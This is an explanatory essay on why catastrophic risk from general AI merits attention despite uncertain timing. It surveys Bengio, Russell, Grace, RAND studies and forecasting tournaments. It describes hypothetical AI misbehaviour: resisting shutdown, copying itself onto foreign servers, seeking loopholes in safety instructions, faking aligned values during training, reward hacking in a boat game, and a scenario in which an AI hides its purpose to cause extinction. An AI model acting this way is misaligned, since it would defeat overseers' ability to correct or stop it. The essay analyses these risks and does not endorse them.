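# Why catastrophic risk from general AI deserves attention although its arrival cannot be dated

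## What does the argument claim?

General AI, also called AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people can. Several companies are racing to build it. Some of the scientists who made modern AI possible rank it with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens as a technology that could cause a catastrophe, and they want governments to prepare now although nobody can say when it will arrive. In its plainest form the argument has five steps:

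1. General AI could do harm on a catastrophic scale.
2. Nobody can predict well when it will arrive.
3. Laws, treaties and safety research take years to put in place.
4. Dangerous abilities may appear before any system outdoes people across the board.
5. The risk therefore deserves serious weight now, next to other catastrophic risks.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes most of these points in reply to people who see no cause for worry. He argues against waiting until AGI exists to regulate it, because nobody knows when it will arrive, and legislation, regulators and treaties need many years, possibly decades. Russell (2022) had already considered harm and timing together in *If We Succeed*, writing that the breakthroughs that lead to general-purpose AI are much harder to predict than the next decade of ordinary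 progress and will have an enormous impact.

Waiting is risky because the arrival date is unknown and preparation is slow, so the danger may arrive before a response is ready if nobody has begun one. The argument needs both premises. If a treaty took a fortnight to negotiate, governments could wait for clear signs of danger and then act. They could also wait if everyone knew that general AI would arrive in 2090. The claim about early dangerous abilities makes the deadline earlier, because a response must be ready before the first dangerous system, which may come well before the first general one. The argument does not require catastrophe to be probable, though its probability should affect how much weight counts as "serious weight".

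Acting early also has risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too soon, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The five steps are a reason to favor acting early, but they do not establish how strongly to favor it or which measures to take.

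### General, superhuman and transformative AI

Researchers set different thresholds for general AI. Bengio means a system at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task, excluding physical work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio co-wrote, sets a lower threshold, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, following a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, and gives each a tenth of the marks; a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. The score is out of date, but with results this uneven, 57% does not mean "a bit over halfway to a person".

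*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also uses ten faculties, and compares a system with a sample of people on each one. People have used "human-level" to mean both beating the median person on all ten and reaching the 99th percentile on all ten, which are very different achievements. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this whole approach, arguing that human cognition is not meaningfully general, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

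The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the term "AGI" is useful even though it is vague. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers climbing into the cloud can't tell which step took them inside, but they were still right to plan for poor visibility and rope themselves together. The word "cloud" was most useful to them while they were still on the ground. Ord thinks the air is already "a bit misty".

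Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive field. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, whatever abilities produce them. Ord uses the term for AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, or that doubles the global rate of technological progress. A system might have such effects without being general. Bengio gives the example of an AI that is as good as the top people at AI research and perhaps at little else. Its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break, multiplying the research workforce that builds the next system.

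None of these labels fits present systems well, because their abilities are so uneven. As of December 2026, the strongest models can do mathematics that no person had managed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof's 17 million lines of code through several proof-checking programs and found every step valid.

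Four days later, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must say how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and leading models from more than one company got it wrong. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and closely related versions of a task. Of the remaining errors, 73% were in visual perception.

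A system's failure at some tasks should not reassure us much, because any danger would come from what it does well, and its blind spots elsewhere may not get in the way. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also be poor evidence that the same system could run a laboratory.

Any description of AI's weak spots also goes out of date quickly. In August 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were not yet better than all humans at all of mathematics, because given their speed they would otherwise have produced far more results. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of them as fully solved, and that the company had set its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly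 nine in ten yielded no released result. Gowers may still have been right, but the evidence had changed within two months. He had expected this, and wrote that his post would soon be of interest mainly as a record of early August.

### The harms in question

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable damage. An engineered virus that killed one person in five would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could eventually rebuild. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove. Many arguments about AI switch between the two, but the five steps of this argument require only a catastrophic risk.

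AI could contribute to such an event through misuse, when a person deliberately uses it to do harm. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, cites a 2022 case in which researchers repurposed a medical research system to look for toxic molecules and within hours had 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. To turn any of these into a weapon, someone would still have to make the chemical and deliver it, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much those material barriers still hold people back.

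Misalignment means that an AI system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. It can occur without malice. The standard small example, also in the Center for AI Safety's collection, is a boat-racing video game. The developers trained an AI to play it by rewarding points, as a stand-in for racing well. The training succeeded in teaching the AI to collect points, but the AI did so by circling around and did not complete the race.

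Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's servers might copy itself onto machines abroad. The loss of control is temporary if engineers track down all the copies within a month, but permanent if the copies spread faster than anyone can find them. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for scenarios with no clear path to regaining control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses it more broadly, for any case where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and serious unintended harm may follow. Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, found that some definitions include failures of current systems while others apply only to very advanced ones, and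 proposed a scale that runs from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control.

These routes can combine. A month after OpenAI launched its model GPT-4 in 2023, a developer used it to run an agent called ChaosGPT with the aim of "destroying humanity". According to the Center for AI Safety, the agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and wrote some tweets, but lacked the ability to go further. With a stronger model, this misuse could have become loss of control.

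It is difficult to tell how long AI systems will remain unable to cause a loss of control. In a February 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not yet cause one in their strict sense of the term, though the systems were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Computer Weekly, reporting on the review, noted that the evidence was too thin to determine when or how systems would gain that ability.

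### What timing pessimism does and does not say

Timing pessimism is the view that nobody can make good predictions of when general AI will arrive. The pessimism is about forecasting, so a timing pessimist may still expect general AI to turn out very well.

A timing pessimist rejects any narrow date held with confidence. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The pessimist objects to the "almost certainly", but the same objection applies equally to an adviser who assures a minister that nothing of the kind can happen for decades. An unpredictable event may still be near, though people often hear "nobody can predict this" as reassurance. Bengio asks who could honestly claim that the decisive advances are certainly not close.

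Ord recommends "broad" timelines, meaning a spread of probability over many years in which some years are more likely than others. He thinks "no idea" would understate the information in such a spread. He also warns against treating a wide range of credible dates as permission to pick a convenient one, as a minister might do to suit existing plans. Respecting the uncertainty means allowing for both the early and the late dates.

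Anyone who accepts this argument has to explain why we should trust experts on what general AI will do if they cannot predict when it will come. Part of the answer is that whether something will happen is a separate question from when. Geologists, for example, can identify a dangerous volcano without dating its next eruption. But they have past eruptions to study, and general AI has no past instances. The claim that the harm could be catastrophic therefore needs its own evidence, because doubt about predicting the timing does not support it.

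### Where the idea came from

Warnings that pair a serious danger with a very loose date are as old as the field. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, gave a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that people would struggle to tell it from a man. If a machine could think, he said, it might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" He believed that this danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote", and still thought it a reason for anxiety.

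In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far outdid the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines would design better ones again, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Many writers quote the passage, which Gizmodo reprints, without its condition that the machine must stay under human control. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

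In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, grouped the dangers of robotics, including intelligent machines, with those of genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, whereas one robot can become many. He also feared that individuals or small groups could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons had required. For AI, this has turned out half right. Small groups cannot afford to build a leading system from scratch, which now costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to Bengio and colleagues, but they can use one, as hundreds of millions of people do every week.

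The comparison reached a mass audience on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the danger of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The statement gives no date, so people who disagreed about timing could all sign it. CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics*, which counted more than 300 signatories, noted that the statement also did not explain how they expected AI to threaten humanity's existence.

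## Why place general AI beside nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics?

The people who signed the 2023 statement put AI next to pandemics and nuclear war in a single sentence, which left no room for their reasons. If the worry is misuse, the reasons are fairly obvious, since a tool that helps a chemist can also help a poisoner. It is harder to explain how AI systems could do catastrophic harm that nobody wanted. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have both tried, and their case comes down to four premises:

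1. AI systems will become able to plan, and to act on their plans, in most areas of life.
2. Their aims will not reliably be the ones that their developers intended.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to deploy them anyway.
4. Nobody will be able to undo some of the resulting mistakes.

### The case for each premise

A system that can work out how to kill people, and has an aim that killing them would serve, is dangerous whether or not it is conscious. Bengio therefore considers it a distraction when people dismiss the idea of a machine that plans because they doubt that machines can truly think or be conscious. In 2024, he thought the missing step was to combine the broad knowledge of GPT-4 with the planning ability of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person but can do nothing else. Claude, the model Alpöge used to find the proof of the Riemann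 hypothesis announced in November 2026, has a good deal of both, at least within mathematics.

Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) focuses on the premise about aims. It describes a "standard model" in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. People can't write down everything they care about, so the objective always omits something, which a capable machine may then sacrifice. The boat-racing AI that circled for points did this harmlessly. In Russell's more serious example, social media algorithms given the objective of getting clicks learned to manipulate what users wanted.

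Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, argued that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody builds one in. Russell replies that almost any objective supplies one, because a machine can't achieve much once it is switched off. A superintelligent machine would expect people to try to switch it off and would take steps to prevent it. He thinks telling people to "just switch it off" is as unhelpful as telling them to beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares.

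Russell doubts that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that its aims were bad and change them. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. For example, a self-driving car that becomes a better driver doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing people. Russell accepts that it might understand the trouble, but argues that its objective would give it no reason to avoid causing it.

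Today's language models fit the standard model only loosely, because they first learn from an enormous amount of human writing and nobody gives them one complete objective. Bengio's version of the argument covers them better. Suppose a company gives an AI a main goal G and a safety instruction S that says in ordinary language what it must not do. If the AI can easily achieve G while respecting every reasonable reading of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to look for a reading of S that still permits G, much as a company's lawyers look for the most profitable reading of a law. A more capable AI will find more loopholes. The engineers may not notice, because they design how the system learns but can't easily inspect what it has learned.

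Bengio separates the problem of controlling AI from the problem of coordinating people. If people coordinated perfectly, they could all avoid any experiment with a real chance of producing an uncontrollable AI, so nobody would need to solve the control problem. Solving only the control problem would not be enough, because a government could use a perfectly obedient AI to oppress its people. In practice, companies are racing each other, and he compares them with fossil fuel companies and the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Those companies kept the profits while other people bore the harm. Uncertainty makes the race more dangerous, because each team of developers can persuade itself that it will find a fix in time.

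The history of nuclear power gives some reason for doubt here. Russell reports that from 1991 to 2010 the world added new nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. He uses this to show that an industry that neglects its risks also loses its benefits. But it also gives AI companies a selfish reason to avoid a disaster. How much that reassures us depends on whether they can learn the lesson before a disaster happens, which the nuclear industry failed to do.

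Societies mostly manage dangerous technologies by trial and error. A company finds a loophole, people suffer, and a legislature closes the loophole. Bengio doubts that we would get many chances to correct our mistakes this way with a superintelligent AI. He also doubts that we could bargain with it, because deals tend to hold only when neither side is confident of defeating the other. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, but survive because people allow it.

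### How strong do the premises have to be?

Each premise could be true to a degree that does little harm or to a degree that ends in disaster. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, centres her critique on this point. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists more than a dozen gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence, which is a stronger conclusion than that it could cause a catastrophe.

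Grace begins with what it means for a system to have a goal. A system that always does whatever best serves one fixed goal has a reason to seek control of everything, because almost any resource might help. But a system can tidy a house, or help Walmart make money, without looking for strange new ways to do so. Grace calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents" and suspects that customers would often prefer them, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. In 2022 the best-known AI products, such as image generators, weren't pursuing anything in the world. Developers now try hard to build systems that act on their own, but Grace's point that such systems need not be single-minded still holds.

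Aims may also be only slightly wrong. People already differ in their values, and most of us would not call it a catastrophe if somebody else's values shaped the distant future, so an AI's values need only be close enough to ours. Grace thinks the gap between the values people try to teach an AI and the ones it learns may be small. As evidence, she points out that a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but AI systems that learned from photographs almost never do. Some earlier writers feared that an AI would lack one essential part of human values, such as our dislike of boredom, and would fill the future with one pleasant moment repeated forever. To Grace, this looks like the child's mistake, made by someone writing out human values by hand.

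She concedes one large exception, since d could be anything if a system understood that it was in training and pretended to have the intended values until it was free to act. Bengio's example of the goal and the safety instruction suggests another weakness in the analogy. An AI with a difficult goal and an inconvenient safety instruction looks for gaps in the instruction, whereas a program that generates faces doesn't look for images that exploit errors in what it has learned about faces. Even a small gap in the instruction could therefore matter a great deal. The analogy is fairly reassuring about ordinary requests but much less so about hard ones.

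I think Grace's best objection, and the hardest to answer quickly, is her argument about power. It weakens the popular picture of a machine that wakes up and takes over more than her argument about values does.

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what millions of other people discovered, built and organised. The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Grace also notes that "MENSA isn't a major force in the world", and the cleverest people do not run it.

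This counts heavily against one slightly superhuman machine taking over in a week, but less heavily against a threat from AI in large numbers. Bengio's imagined company, with hundreds of thousands of copies of one excellent AI researcher, would have a workforce at least as large as the Manhattan Project's. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating. She thinks the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total, how much of it serves their own aims, and how much money, legal standing and trust people give them.

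Grace's last objection is that the argument proves too much. Most of it still works if "AI" is replaced with "corporation", because corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any individual. They cause real trouble, but few people expect them to end the world. An obvious answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or leak documents, and that a corporation can't copy its whole staff overnight. Grace anticipates this answer and replies that the argument should then include it. She is right, and the repaired argument needs the extra premise that AI systems could carry out their plans without much human cooperation. A corporation that replaced most of its staff with AI would also lose the check that employees provide.

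Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she could not see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Four dangers compared

If AI could cause a catastrophe, it might do so very differently from a bomb or a virus. The table compares AI with three other dangers.

| | General AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
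| Who can cause the harm? | Developers, users and possibly the system itself | Nine states | States, and perhaps small skilled groups | Billions of people together |
| Can people reverse it? | Yes, while they can still shut the system down | Not after launch, though survivors could rebuild | Only partly, with isolation, treatment and vaccines | Very slowly |
| Are there past cases? | None on a catastrophic scale | Two bombings in 1945 and several near misses | Some attacks, but none known to have killed 100,000 people | Yes, warming is under way |
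| How fast does it spread? | Software can copy itself in minutes | Missiles arrive within about an hour | Weeks or months | Decades |
| What safeguards exist? | Company tests and monitoring, and some new laws | Deterrence, treaties and inspections | A treaty without inspectors, disease surveillance and vaccines | Treaties, emission cuts and adaptation |

Of the three, AI looks most dangerous where wide access combines with speed. Inspectors can look for the materials and facilities that nuclear weapons need, whereas anyone who obtains a copy of an AI model can copy it again. Companies also earn a great deal by giving the public better AI, which is not true of warheads. Unlike a warhead or a virus, an AI system with an aim of its own could notice what defenders were doing and plan around it.

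In some ways AI is less alarming than nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics. An AI needs chips, electricity and people to maintain both, while a virus needs only hosts to spread. People can still switch off today's systems. AI can also help design vaccines or find weaknesses in a computer network before an attacker does, so its spread strengthens defenders as well as attackers. And nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon can do.

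Russell mocks the idea that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have. By the same reasoning, nuclear weapons would have seemed safe in 1944. Still, the lack of past cases makes the size of the danger very hard to estimate. The American research institute RAND assessed AI in *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos* (2024), alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It found that the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay constant or fall over the next decade, while the other four risks appear to be growing because of what people do.

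### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025 another team at RAND studied whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis.

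They thought an AI would probably fail to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

Disease worried the team more. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But they judged that a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off when the pandemic began.

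Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team found that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running after society collapsed. The team thought that somebody could plausibly build such a system, perhaps by accident, but that extinction itself could not happen by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) notes that an AI could still cause considerable devastation if it fell short of extinction.

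Vermeer's analysis is useful evidence about extinction but weak evidence against catastrophe, because billions could die in its nuclear scenario even though some people survive. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* also disputes the conclusion about extinction. It argues that once people had permanently lost control, an AI would not need to act quickly and could eliminate isolated communities over centuries. This reply assumes the loss of control that sceptics doubt. If that happened, though, secrecy and persuasion would matter much less, because nobody could stop the AI.

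### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tried to quantify these dangers. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions in forecasting tournaments.

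The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next they worked in mixed teams, and in the last stage they read another team's arguments before making their final forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts. They also offered money for persuasive arguments.

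In the tournament, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives median estimates for the period up to 2100. The AI figures come from a report that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. The nuclear figures come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the disease figures from Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the totals from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

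| Danger | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

A different group of experts answered for each row, with about 30 on AI, 13 on nuclear weapons and only seven on biological risk. The organisers asked about deadly pathogens only in separate surveys, because they feared that open discussion would give somebody dangerous ideas. Most of the superforecasters answered every question, so their forecasts are a safer basis for comparing the dangers. They thought AI about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but five times as likely to cause extinction.

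Dividing the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by their median for catastrophe gives a rough guide to how often they expected a catastrophe to end in extinction. The result is about one in six for AI, compared with one in 54 for nuclear weapons. Their reasons for the low nuclear figure resemble Vermeer's. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and some people live on remote islands. They disagreed most about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could trigger one, while others doubted that even a global war would.

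Even for nuclear weapons, participants struggled to find a starting point for their estimates. Most took the historical rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, because the 1945 bombings killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that this choice alone could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. For AI, participants had no comparable history and argued instead about whether advanced AI would arrive and how it could kill people in remote places. The more worried participants replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

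The low AI figures partly reflect doubt that general AI will come soon. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that it arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Someone who expects general AI earlier than the superforecasters did should therefore not adopt their 0.38% without adjustment. The superforecasters also made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

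The newer nuclear estimates in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) can't be compared with the 12% for AI, because their threshold of 10 million deaths is about an eightieth of the tournament's. The median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons kill at least that many people by 2045 was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters.

### Why argument did not close the gap

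The experts' and superforecasters' views barely converged, although the organisers had hoped they would as experts contributed knowledge and superforecasters contributed judgement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them in their lifetimes. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

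Some participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format. Participants had debated in comment threads, and one recalled waiting more than a week for most replies. The choice of experts may also have mattered. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI.

The institute tested several of these explanations in a smaller study in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, forecast and argued, this time with video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, both groups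 could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of their disagreement.

The two groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics contributed little to the concerned group's small fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4.

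The researchers then looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics said, however, that such demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would.

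The sceptics and the concerned group both put about a 90% chance on AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045; the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, on very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery.

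The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion did not change either starting point, and track records offer little help so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

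### Are the high estimates inflated?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks many published estimates of existential risk are far too high. In his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he examines estimates for climate change, AI and engineered pathogens, and argues that the evidence for them is much weaker than such high numbers require. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he criticises the idea of an intelligence explosion, which I. J. Good predicted and many high estimates assume. New ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances, and if AI speeds up one part of research, progress may still have to wait for the slowest part, such as building chips or running experiments.

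The spread of published figures supports his suspicion that something is wrong with at least some of them. Hadshar lists Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 and Fodor's estimate of 0.0005% by the same date. Ord's definition is broader than extinction, but that can hardly explain a 20,000-fold difference. In the tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also tended to give lower estimates of the risk. The five highest-scoring AI experts had a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe, against 12% for all AI experts. Five people is a very small sample, though, and skill at predicting other people's forecasts may not carry over to predicting events as far off as 2100.

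Thorstad's criticism most weakens estimates that depend on a sudden explosion in AI capability. The four premises don't require one, because AI systems could take over more and more work across several decades, and people could gradually lose control without any machine rapidly redesigning itself. The sceptics in the 2023 study expected slow change but still put the chance of a very bad long-run outcome at 30%.

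Thorstad and Bengio also disagree about who must supply strong evidence. Bengio wants it from anyone who concludes that there is nothing to worry about, because the stakes are so high, while Thorstad expects it from people who predict something unprecedented. But the comparison with nuclear weapons does not depend on accepting Ord's 10% or the experts' 12%. The superforecasters doubted most of the theoretical arguments and still thought an AI catastrophe about half as likely as a nuclear one. To remove AI from the list, a critic would have to show that the superforecasters' estimate was also many times too high.

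## How well have past predictions about AI held up?

The superforecasters gave low estimates of the danger from AI partly because they doubted that general AI would come soon. Since the 1950s, researchers have published predictions of when thinking machines would arrive, and some of those dates have passed, so we can check them.

### Early optimists and early sceptics

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, and people have quoted him ever since as a warning against hype. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many such predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that Simon went on to list jobs in which people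 would keep an advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. The forecast was therefore less extreme than its reputation, though still badly wrong about 1980.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". A more famous quotation, from a 1970 article in Life magazine, has him predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article's errors give good reason to believe him. The journalist, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months.

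I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, changed his forecast more than once. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, to within a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was about fifteen years later than his 1959 guess.

These men chose to publish their views, but a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, the earliest that Muehlhauser found, included people who had made no public predictions. Computers with adult human intelligence were expected within 20 years by 27% of respondents, in 20 to 50 years by 32%, and later than that by 42%. No such computer existed in 2022, so roughly three in five respondents had predicted too early a date, but the largest group was right to expect a wait of more than 50 years.

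Some sceptics instead underestimated what computers would be able to do. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition and that computers cannot have it, but computers now translate for millions of people every day. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a better case in a 1965 report for RAND, and Muehlhauser judges his criticisms of the methods of the time largely correct. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer that follows hand-written rules. His claim about hand-written rules held up well, but a reader who took "digital computer" literally would have been wrong about today's AI, which runs on digital computers and learns from data.

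Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful. In 1961 he suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a machine in which groups of parts work together and no single part has an easily described job. That is a fair description of the neural networks behind today's language models. In 1963 he wrote that he did not expect imitating the brain's nerve cells to produce spectacular results for a decade or two, and he was right.

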